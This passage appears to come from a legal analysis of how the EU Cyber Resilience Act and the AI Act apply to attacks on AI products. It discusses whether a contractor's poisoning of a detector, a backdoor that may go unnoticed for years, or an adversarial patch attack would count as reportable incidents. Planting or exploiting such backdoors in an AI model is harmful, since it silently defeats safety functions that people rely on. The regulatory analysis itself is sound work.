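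A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The product must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

The Act's reporting rules are harder to apply to attacks on models. The contractor's poisoning of the detector could count as a severe incident, because the Act's explanation of the term includes incidents in a manufacturer's development process. But the deadline starts only when the supplier becomes aware of the incident, and a backdoor can go unnoticed for years. A patch attack might count as an exploited flaw, but the supplier would need reliable evidence that the missed alarm was not an ordinary error. In the first scenario in the ranking, the worker who walks behind a parked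 lorry exploits no flaw in the product, and the incident would probably never be reported.
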